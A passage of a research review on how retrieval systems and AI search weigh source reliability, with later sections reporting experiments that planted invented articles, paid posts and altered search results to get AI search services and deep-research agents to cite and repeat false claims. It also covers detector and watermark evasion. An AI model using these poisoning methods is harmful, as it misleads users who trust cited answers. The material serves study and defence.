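Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of three collections and added a false document, written by a language model, for each question. In one condition, the system used ideal credibility scores, apparently based on knowing which documents were false. In the other, a language model supplied the scores. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer when Llama 3 8B wrote the answers and the system used one of its two ways of presenting the evidence.

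| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval, false document added | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| ReliableRAG without the scoring step | 37.8% | 30.1% | 17.2% |
| ReliableRAG, scores from a model | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

Ideal credibility scores improved results by 12 to 16 percentage points over the version without scoring. Scores from a model improved them by about two points on two collections and not at all on the third. When a model assigned the scores, most of ReliableRAG's advantage over ordinary retrieval therefore came from breaking documents into facts and linking them, rather than from judging which facts were credible. The best results across all the language models and versions tested show the same gap. On HotpotQA,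 the best result was 55.1% with ideal scores and 40.3% with a model's scores.

### Spreading a few judgments between documents

Another way to use a small amount of outside information is to pass it from one document to the next. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, link documents that support each other, contradict each other or come from the same source. Users mark some documents as reliable or unreliable. The program then gives every document i a trust score t(i) between 0 and 1, choosing the scores that minimise

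the sum over supporting or same-source pairs of w × (t(i) − t(j))²
+ the sum over contradicting pairs of w × (t(i) + t(j) − 1)²
+ the sum over marked documents of (t(i) − y(i))².

Here w is the program's confidence in the link, and y is 0.9 for a document marked reliable and 0.1 for one marked unreliable. Suppose a user marks page A as reliable, page B contradicts A, and page C comes from the same publisher as B. Scores of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for both B and C make every term zero, so C gets a low score even though nobody has checked it.

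The marks are essential because the links alone cannot show which side of a dispute is right. If you replace every score t with 1 − t, the first two sums do not change. Classical truth discovery has the same reversal problem with yes/no questions.

Li and Chen tested the system on 300 questions from each of three collections. For half of the questions, they added synthetic documents that contradicted the correct answer. They simulated the user feedback by labelling 30% of the documents, or about 240 in the smallest collection. The table gives results for two of the collections, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

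| How the system used the labels | Answers correct | Genuine documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ordinary retrieval) | 31% | 51% |
| Only for the labelled documents | 36% | 62% |
| Spread through support and contradiction | 44% | 79% |
| Also spread through shared sources | 49% | 92% |

The last row overstates how well the method would work with real publishers. These two collections had no information about publishers, so Li and Chen invented source groups and never put genuine and false documents in the same group. One correct label could therefore reveal whether a whole group was genuine or false, whereas real publishers mix true and false claims. The third row is a fairer guide, and its result is encouraging given how poor the links were. In one collection, the program found only 18% of the contradictions between genuine and false documents, and 65% of those it reported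 were real.

In another test, on 100 questions whose Google results contained natural conflicts, the system answered 59% correctly, compared with 56% for the best rival and 48% for ordinary retrieval. The three-point lead over the best rival could easily be chance, and the rivals did not have the labels.

Labels helped the rest of the collection more here than in Berti-Equille's experiment, because a label directly changes the scores of every linked document. This could help against copied errors, because marking one copy as false would lower the scores of all the others. But the program would have to find the links first, and it might also lower the scores of accurate pages from the same origin.

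### Language models as data-fusion tools

A language model can replace the truth-discovery algorithm. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini conflicting claims about a book, film or flight, with the name of each source, and asked for the correct values. They compared its answers with those of four classical methods on real web data, including the bookstore and flight collections from earlier truth-discovery research. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of chosen values that are true with the share of true values that the method chose. A perfect score is 1.

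| Method | Books | Films | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Latent Truth Model | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o-mini beat every classical method on all three collections, though its score on each is for the best of 16 prompts. Kucuk and colleagues then ran the other two models with only those best prompts. Claude scored low on flights mostly because of missing values, since 77% of the values it gave were right. The low score may therefore reflect a problem with the format of its answers more than poor judgment.

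Part of the language model's advantage comes from matching times written in different formats rather than from judging sources. The flight sites wrote times with or without a date or time zone. A program that compares text literally counts "08:00 AM" and "2011-12-01 08:00AM EST" as votes for different answers, while a language model can count them as agreeing. The classical methods also did not include copy detection, which had given the best result in Li and colleagues' one-day flight test.

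Kucuk and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o-mini was relying on remembered timetables by replacing each flight number with a meaningless code. Its best score fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and 15 of 16 prompts still scored higher than the best classical method. But the model could apparently still see the sources' names, such as "aa" for American Airlines. The correct answers in Li and colleagues' flight collection came from the airlines' own websites, so a model that recognised an airline's name and trusted it would do well. This would be a sensible use of background knowledge, but it would not show that the model had inferred reliability from the claims.

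The wording of the prompt mattered much more on books. GPT-4o-mini scored at most 0.53, below majority voting, when the prompts used general terms such as "entity" and "value" instead of naming books and authors.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

These data-fusion results do not test whether a model can judge AI-written text, because the flight errors date from 2011 and the bookstore listings are older. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models can miss errors it would have made itself.

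Goldman's likelihood ratio measures how much a judging model's approval should change the odds that a claim is true. If the model accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false claims that people make, its approval multiplies the odds that a person's claim is true by 9. If it accepts 90% of the true claims but 60% of the false claims made by a similar model, its approval multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

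ReliableRAG's tests used falsehoods that an AI was told to write, which are probably easier to recognise than ordinary AI mistakes. A model instructed to write something false usually has to depart from the answer it would otherwise give, so a similar model has a fair chance of rejecting the falsehood. But the similar model may make the same unintended mistakes itself. For example, Williamson and Piattoeva are real researchers who work on related subjects, so a judging model could find the nonexistent article attributed to them credible for the same reasons that a chatbot would invent it.

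None of these studies compared how well a model judges unintended errors made by models in its own family, by other models and by people. Such a comparison would show how much of the model's approval is independent evidence.

### Whether models use what they know about sources

An ordinary chatbot gets no reliability scores, but it often gets the name of the site that made a claim. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) tested how 13 models use this information in about 670,000 trials. A model first answered a question with a number, such as the percentage of Americans who viewed God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then told it that a particular news site gave another figure and asked again for its answer. The site's figure was either correct or was one third, half, twice or three times the correct value. The 132 sites varied in popularity and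 in reliability, which the researchers took from a combination of published ratings.

How far a model shifted its position correlated only weakly with the site's reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07). In comparisons that held the question and the distortion constant, models shifted further for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. Two models gave similar results when the prompt presented the claim as something they had found through a web search.

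When the researchers told models to rate the site's reliability first and update accordingly, the correlation between the size of the update and the site's actual reliability rose to 0.089. The correlation with the models' own ratings was much higher, at 0.46. Those ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. So models can partly distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones but make little use of this ability unless told to. The 0.46 correlation may overstate how closely the updates follow the ratings, because the models rated each site after seeing its claim, and an implausible number in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the update.

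Other simple instructions had mixed effects. Telling models to treat the claim as evidence in a Bayesian calculation made them more sensitive to reliability, but also made them abandon more correct answers. Asking them to check their first answer helped them keep correct answers.

Newer models have since been released and may do better, but the trend among those tested was not promising. Larger and newer models were generally better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but not at favouring reliable sites. GPT-4o's correlation with reliability was 0.06, and GPT-5's was 0.03.

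The experiment also differs from searching the web because Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned figures to sites regardless of reliability, so that they could measure the two effects separately. A reliable site was therefore no more likely to give the true figure, and a model that ignored the site's name lost no useful evidence, although it would on the web.

### How test errors differ from web errors

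In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) examined disagreements in real search results. They collected an average of nine results for each of 458 questions. Trained annotators then classified how the results differed.

| What the results contained | Questions |
|---|---|
| The same answer, or nearly the same | 161 |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
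| Outdated information | 62 |
| Misinformation | 5 |

Cattan and colleagues chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions do not describe ordinary searches. Still, they found outdated information 12 times as often as misinformation, which is what most of the experiments add. Scoring publishers for reliability does little about outdated pages, because a good newspaper's article from 2022 may be as out of date as a blog post from the same year. To handle outdated pages, a system needs the date each page was written.

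The best language model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the kind of conflict only 65% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, models responded as the researchers considered appropriate, for example by giving the latest figure or presenting both sides of a debate, on 59% to 68% of questions. When the prompt stated the kind of conflict, they did so on 88% to 91%.

The benchmark's annotators looked for differences between search results, so they would probably have recorded no conflict if all nine pages repeated the same mistake. The five cases of misinformation therefore do not show how often the results were wrong.

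The false documents in the other experiments also represent shared errors poorly. Some are lone documents that contradict good evidence, and others come from sources that are usually wrong, which makes them easier to identify. Websites that rely on the same language model may be right about nearly everything but share a few errors.

Suppose seven sites rely on one model that is right 95% of the time, and three independent sites are also right 95% of the time. RA-RAG could estimate every site's reliability perfectly and give all ten the same weight. If it then counted all ten votes, it would repeat all of the model's mistakes, because the seven sites would always outvote the other three. Consulting only the top four sites would not reliably help, because all ten would be tied and any four could be chosen. Neither RA-RAG nor the other retrieval systems have a step that counts the seven sites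 as one vote.

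## How much of the web is AI text, and whether it can be identified

A program must identify seven pages as the work of one language model before it can count them as a single vote. Researchers estimating how common such pages are face a similar task, and nearly all of them use detectors, which are programs that judge from a text's wording whether AI produced it.

### Counting the pages

The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 490,000 English-language web pages, 10,000 drawn at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web. The snapshots run from January 2021 to July 2026 and come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives public web pages about once a month. A free detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Bestvater and colleagues counted every page that scored at least 0.2,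 so their figures include pages that a person wrote and AI substantially edited.

In July 2026, 10% of the web pages the Pew Research Center studied showed signs of AI authorship. Many of the others are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Among pages dated after the release, the share was 35%. However, according to Pew's account of its methods, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and these pages may not be typical of the rest. The share also varies by type of site, from about 10% of .com pages in 2026 to about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

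In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues at Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive counted new sites instead of existing pages. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive's index, covering August 2022 to May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, allowed only one page per site so that large sites would not dominate, and took the oldest archived copy of each page. They ran each page's longest English paragraph through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new sites.

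In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to correct for detectors' mistakes. They scored 5.1 million archived pages in many languages, using two detectors for pages with English text and one for the rest. To estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human text, they looked at pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, and they used labelled collections to measure how much AI text the detectors miss. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, as did 33% of pages entirely in English.

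Other studies examine material closer to what a verifier would retrieve. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for sites whose prose is mostly AI-written, judging each site by 15 pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in answer to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports Graphite's analysis of new articles. Graphite is the search-marketing firm where Druck and Smith work.

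| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages entirely in English, August 2026 | 33% |
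| He and Govindan | Sites archived January–July 2026, mostly AI text | 21% |
| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing results for how-to questions, 2025 | 14% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Sources cited by four AI search engines | 16% |
| Axios, on Graphite | New articles, 2025 | about 50% |

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages in the same summer needs explaining. Part of it comes from the correction for errors. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

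true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, and it missed 28% of the AI text in one English benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used. Correcting Pew's 10% for those error rates gives (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and they found AI text about twice as often on long pages as on short ones. They calculate that without these restrictions the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They treat this as matching Pew's result, although 10% is below that range.

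Their own estimate is also less certain than its stated range of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. The share of flagged pages could rise after 2022 because AI text increased or because the detectors made more false alarms. The flags alone don't show which, and truth discovery has the same kind of identifiability problem. The main estimate assumes that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Assuming no change gives 28%, though this fits the data much worse. In a small trial that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift the model allowed.

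Most studies agree more on where AI text appears than on how much of it there is. Visokay and colleagues found it on 12% of pages from the most heavily linked sites and 27% of pages from the least linked. Still, 44% of He and Govindan's 10,000 Bing searches returned at least one mostly AI-written site in the top ten. Mostly AI-written sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites, so Bing showed little sign of the preference for AI text that some retrievers have in laboratory tests.

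### Did the web become less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues also measured how similar the sampled pages were in meaning each month, and found that similarity rose with the share of AI text (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). AI pages were on average 33% more similar to each other than other pages were. This comparison used random pairs of pages, mostly on unrelated subjects, so it cannot show whether pages about the same question give the same answer.

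The researchers found no significant fall in factual accuracy as the share of AI text rose. They had GPT-4o-mini pick up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty people recruited online then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, or having conflicting or insufficient evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of claims marked as refuted. Its correlation with the share of AI text was −0.19 (p = 0.27), so errors were slightly less common in months with more AI text, but the difference could easily be chance.

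This test could have missed quite a large effect. Each person checked five pages, so together they covered at most 250 pages, or seven or eight a month, with no more than about 38 claims a month. If 5% of claims on human-written pages and 10% on AI pages were wrong, the expected error rate would rise only from 5% to 6.75% as the share of AI pages rose from zero to 35%. With 38 claims a month, the measured rate would typically vary by 3.5 percentage points in either direction by chance. The expected correlation would be about 0.14, but it would have to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant over 33 months.

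The result is therefore good evidence against a collapse in accuracy, but AI pages could still make twice as many mistakes as human ones. A direct comparison would be more sensitive, and about 600 claims from each group would probably be enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%.

### Why the share of AI text does not measure shared error

A verifier who knew exactly how many pages AI had written still would not know how often pages make the same mistake. A doctor can publish a correct article that a chatbot wrote from accurate notes, and a blogger can copy a wrong date from another blog without using AI.

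Where a page's claims came from matters more than who chose its words. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) distinguish a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what its author decided to say. If a student asks a chatbot for the causes of a war and writes up the answer in their own words, the prose is human but any mistakes probably came from the model. In tests on stories that people had written from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI origin of the ideas in 98% of cases, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. A plot may be easier to recognise than a list of facts.

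Measuring shared error directly would require labelled questions. Researchers could retrieve ten pages for each one and compare how often two AI pages are wrong together with how often two human pages are. Suppose every page is wrong 10% of the time. Independent pages would both be wrong on 1% of questions. If two human pages are both wrong on 3% and two AI pages on 5%, the correlations between their errors are

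(0.03 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.22 and (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.44.

Ten human pages would then count as 3.3 independent sources and ten AI pages as 2, using the formula for the effective number of sources. Human pages are already far from independent in this invented example, so the share of AI text would explain only part of the problem.

Finding out why the pages agree would also require tracing each wrong answer back through archived copies to its first appearance. The closest large-scale work deals with academic references, because a search can usually establish whether a cited paper exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked the references in four large collections of research papers and estimates that at least 146,932 references in papers published in 2025 were hallucinated. That count doesn't separate references that were copied from those a model invented afresh, and a verifier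 would need to know how many there were of each.

Ordinary claims are harder to trace because pages may repeat a falsehood without endorsing it. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that fed generated text back to language models. More of the resulting texts contained the complete false claim, but fewer explicitly endorsed it. A study tracing such claims would therefore have to record whether each page asserts the claim, attributes it to someone or denies it.

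Shared ownership is another clue that a site is AI-written, and it takes less work to check. He and Govindan found 18 AI-written sites whose advertising income goes to the same account. Each covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to one fictitious author, and together they have more than 290,000 posts. A truth-discovery program that scores web domains would treat them as 18 separate sources. Among sites with an advertising or affiliate code, 17% of the mostly AI-written ones shared it with another site, compared with 9% of the others.

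### What detectors can do

Early AI-text detectors deserved their bad reputation. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The best current detectors are much more accurate. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, tested detectors and general-purpose language models on about 36,000 documents from 24 benchmarks. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one, a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

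The false-positive rate is crucial when AI pages are rare. If a share p of pages are AI-written, and a detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the probability that a flagged page is really AI-written is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a detector catches 97% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If 10% of pages are AI-written, 92% of the pages it flags will be AI-written. If only 1% of pages are AI-written, that share falls to 49%, though it would be 99% if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of human text.

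In Pew's results, nearly all the pages that Open Pangram flagged in 2021 and 2022 must have been false alarms. The last column below assumes that Open Pangram's false-positive rate has not changed since then.

| Type of site | Flagged, 2021–22 | Flagged, 2026 | Share of 2026 flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 10% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 17% |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.0% | 50% |
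| .gov | 0.3% | 0.8% | 41% |

A verifier that rejected every page flagged as AI-generated would be wrong about roughly half of the flagged university and government pages, which are often among its best sources. This estimate is very rough because it rests on about 16 flagged .edu pages and about 5 flagged .gov pages.

To check that its results did not depend on one detector, the Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram 3.3, a commercial model. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, which sounds reassuring, but most pages are human-written and both detectors pass most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

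kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A kappa of 0.61 with 96% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 90%. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, each flagged about 5.4%. In that case, both flagged 3.4% of pages and only one flagged another 4%, so they disagreed on more than half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

Agreement between two detectors made by the same company is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones, because the two can miss many of the same texts. Visokay and colleagues found considerable overlap between the texts missed by Open Pangram and those missed by the newer Pangram 4, with a correlation of 0.43 on one benchmark. They left Pangram 4 out of their estimate to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Instead, they paired Open Pangram with Binoculars, which works on a different principle, and found that the two detectors'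 errors on human text were almost exactly independent.

Free detectors also fall behind new models. A method by He and Govindan combines Binoculars scores from 15 pages of a site. It missed only about 2% of the AI-written sites they made in 2025 with the website builder Wix, but it missed all 67 they made in September 2026, after Wix had updated its builder. It also missed all the sites they made with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Averaging over more pages does not help when the detector makes the same mistake on all of them. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. A verifier with only ten pages of average length to check would pay far less, about $3.80 with Pangram or 27 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol at the prices Desai and colleagues report.

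Mixed authorship is harder to identify reliably than fully AI-written text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Both produced very few false alarms with their "AI" label, but many more when "mixed" also counted as AI. People can also disguise AI text. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram's high scores for AI-written abstracts largely disappeared after the abstracts were rewritten to look human.

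Language models can often identify which company's model wrote a text, which may be the most useful result for grouping pages. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though no model exceeded 35% for the other eight companies. A verifier could use this to apply weights based on known base models. It would still overcount the evidence when models from different companies make the same mistakes, which Kohli found they often do.

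### Pages from before late 2022

An archived copy from before ChatGPT's release is very strong evidence that a chatbot did not write the page. For example, if a paper archived in 2021 had cited the nonexistent article by Williamson and Piattoeva, ChatGPT could not have been the source of the reference. Finding no archived copy from before the release would prove little, because archives miss many pages.

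A page's date must come from the archive, since publishers can print any date. In their study, He and Govindan had to discard 2.5% of page dates as clearly wrong, mostly because the dates were later than the archived copy or came from a copyright notice. Dates in a text can also mislead language models. Opus 5.5's accuracy in recognising AI prose based on human ideas fell from 80% to 35% when it argued that a text must predate language models because of a date in it.

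An old site can contain new AI-written pages. Of the 2,470 mostly AI-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, 68% had an archived page from before 2023. Some had expired and changed owners. CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic articles about subjects from the weather to tattoos. Other sites kept the same subject, but their writing style changed. Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% showed a clear shift towards AI-like text, about 14 times as many as expected by chance. A reliability score given to a site before 2022 may therefore not apply to the text it publishes now.

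Old pages don't cover anything that has happened since they were written, and some of their information may be outdated. They also aren't independent of each other, as the flight websites of 2011 and the phantom reference show. Restricting a search to old pages removes chatbots as a shared cause of what the pages say, but leaves all the older shared causes in place.

### Signed credentials and watermarks

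A content credential is a signed record attached to a file. The publisher's software lists facts such as who made the file, when and with which tools, and calculates a short code, called a hash, from the content. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone has changed even one word, the new hash won't match the one in the record. The main standard, C2PA, grew out of work on photographs and video, where files usually stay in one piece. Text is easier to separate from its credential, because someone can copy a paragraph into another page without it.

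A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer builds into its choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new division at each step. The model chooses green words more often. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a program with the key can count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, give or take 7. Ordinary text would reach 140 less than once in 100 million times. If someone rewrites watermarked text so that only half of the pattern survives, the count falls from 140 to about 120, which ordinary text reaches about three times in a thousand. A program that flagged every page with a count that high would wrongly flag about 3,000 of every million human-written pages.

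Watermarking depends on the model having several ways to word a text. A model can express an opinion in many ways but has little choice of words when it gives a date or a surname, so a short factual statement carries almost no watermark. Watermarking also requires the developer to cooperate, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

Neither detection nor watermarking can yet separate AI text from human text across the open web. The prevalence studies from 2026 all relied on detectors, and Dolezal and colleagues note that no watermarks were available for their archived pages. They report that numerous countries have passed rules that rely on detection or watermarking, but they doubt these rules will be enough because text watermarks are easy to evade. They suggest that signed proof of human authorship may work better. Such proof would have to cover more than publication,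 since a person can paste a chatbot's answer into a document and sign it. While most honest publishers sign nothing, a missing signature is very weak evidence that AI wrote a page.

Both methods show where a text came from, not whether it is true. *Cureus* could have signed the article that treated bixonimania as a real disease, and the signature would have been valid. Credentials might be more useful for identifying copies, because a C2PA record can list the earlier files that went into a new one. If ten news sites kept such a record when they printed the same agency story, a verifier could count them as one source without having to detect shared errors. But the record contains only what each publisher chooses to declare, and a site that rewrites other people's articles to attract advertising has little reason to declare its sources.

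## Field tests and cases from deployed AI search

Someone who publishes an invented claim can trace its later repetitions without a detector or a signed record. Researchers have used this method to test live AI search services, which search the web and write answers that cite the pages they find.

### Planting an invented idea

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied ten services: ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese ones. They asked each service 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. On average, a pair of services shared only six or seven of their 20 most-cited sites. Ownership explains some of the difference. Baidu's Wenxin took 24% of its citations from Baidu's own sites, about 14 times the share those sites had on other services. On average, eight of each service's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users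 publish.

In April 2026 the researchers published articles about three subjects on nine sites. Two were invented, a keyboard and a technique for spacecraft fuel tanks called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". The third was the much-discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, but the articles about it relied on an invented report. Every article contained made-up names and figures that the services had not mentioned beforehand. Every day for a week, the researchers asked all ten services the same five questions about each subject.

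Eight of the ten services cited the invented technique within seven days. Across all three subjects, 17.5% of the 1,004 responses cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a made-up detail. The rates for each subject are much higher because Liu and colleagues start counting on the day a service first cites an article on that subject and leave out services that never do. The last column below gives an estimated rate for all ten services over the whole week, assuming each subject had a third of the responses.

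| Subject | Services that cited it | Cited, after first citation | Made-up detail repeated, after first citation | Cited, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented technique | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | about 39% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | about 9% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | about 5% |

The contrast suggests that existing coverage offers some protection. When nobody else has written about a subject, the planted articles may be the only pages that match the question, whereas on a familiar subject they compete with many others. The invented keyboard complicates this explanation. Nobody else had written about it either, yet over the whole week the services cited the articles about it almost as rarely as those about programmers. But many pages discuss real keyboards, and these may also help answer a question about which keyboard to buy. The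 protection may therefore depend on how many pages address the question, whether or not they mention the invented thing.

The experiment tested only one subject of each kind, so it cannot settle this. The questions also differed, moving from definitions to comparisons for the technique and towards a purchase for the keyboard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate a single cause.

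In their follow-up with ten more invented subjects, citation rates varied widely even though none of the subjects had any earlier coverage. The share of responses citing a planted article ranged from 0% for a scented storage box, whose name the services apparently misread, to 58% for a photography project. The three consumer products had the lowest rates, which is consistent with pages about real products competing with planted ones, but three products are too few to establish this.

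Across all ten subjects, the rate was 32.4%, with a published 95% confidence interval of 30.4% to 34.4%. That interval was calculated as if the 2,100 responses were independent, but responses about the same subject tend to succeed or fail together. Using the spread between subjects instead gives an interval of about 21% to 44%. By this measure, the 2,100 responses provide about as much information as 86 independent ones.

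An answer can also cite a page without repeating its claims. In the follow-up, 680 responses cited a planted article and 604 contained a made-up detail. For the keyboard, the numbers after the first citation were 31 and 4. Liu and colleagues counted whether details appeared, not how the answer presented them, so these counts may include answers that didn't present the details as true.

The researchers deleted the original false articles after 11 days, but several services, including ByteDance's Doubao, still cited them during the next four days.

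In one of two smaller tests relevant to how AI search treats repetition, researchers published between one and 20 articles about each of six invented subjects. The subject with one article received 24 citations and the subject with 20 received 128, although the same team had written all the articles. You would expect this from services that don't discount pages with a common origin, but the subjects themselves may account for some of the difference. An answer that cites more pages is also not necessarily more confident.

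In the other test, the researchers paid a marketing company to publish 13 posts on five sites about a fictitious imaging technique. Within an hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details. A truth-discovery program that scores websites would have counted the five sites as separate sources, although the claim came from a single origin.

### User-written pages in research reports

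Deep-research agents write long reports with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how often five of these agents cite pages that ordinary users can write or edit, such as Reddit threads, YouTube videos and Wikipedia articles. The study used 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, dating apps and how to cancel a cable subscription.

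| System | Citations | User-written share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 748 | 0.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 5,157 | 12.1% |
| Co-STORM (open) | 1,945 | 16.9% |
| STORM (open) | 4,956 | 18.6% |
| OmniThink (open) | 428 | 18.9% |

The average Gemini report cited 29 pages, three or four of them user-written. OpenAI's system cited only three user-written pages across all 176 reports. Outsiders cannot tell whether it doesn't retrieve such pages or reads them without citing them, because the commercial systems show only their citations. User-written pages would probably make up a smaller share of citations for ordinary questions, since Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which they expected to find such pages.

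Gemini also cited each of 102 user-written pages in answer to at least two questions on the same topic, and it cited one video about cancelling a cable subscription 19 times. A person who rephrases the question may therefore get a second report that agrees with the first because both used the same video.

To test the effect of a false statement on such a page, Zhang and colleagues altered the search results inside the three open systems, without posting anything online. The added text recommended something that does not exist, such as a restaurant or a dating app. When a system received this text, its final report mentioned the invented item 38% to 51% of the time, depending on the system. The overall rate was 22% to 37%, because the search did not always return the altered page. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in reports much more often than an invented cryptocurrency, perhaps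 because the model treated an unknown currency more cautiously.

These rates may not apply to the commercial products, because all three open systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and the researchers could not alter what OpenAI's and Google's systems retrieved. Zhang told the technology site 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. Zhang's experiment did not test this, because it never put the same claim on both kinds of page, but Ashkinaze and colleagues found something similar for news sites.

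### An invented disease and an invented champion

The fake eye disease bixonimania spread further than any of these planted claims. Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg led the team that invented it and described it in two preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Smithsonian magazine reports that she had not expected preprints to influence chatbots so much, since she calls them "academia's sort of tabloids". By April 2024, chatbots including Microsoft's Copilot were referring to the condition.

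The claim then reached the since-retracted article in the medical journal *Cureus*, which cited the preprints as legitimate sources, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026). The newsletter aicentral reports that Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who compile references with AI tools and do not check them. An AI tool may have passed the claim from her team's preprints to the article, or the article's authors may have found the preprints themselves.

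Either way, the disease has one origin, but a program that counts pages would count the two preprints and the article as three sources, and one that counts publishers would count two. The article's peer review did not make it more reliable if nobody had opened the preprints, which contained obvious jokes. aicentral says that *Cureus* retracted the article after an inquiry by the journal *Nature*, which was outside this chain of sources.

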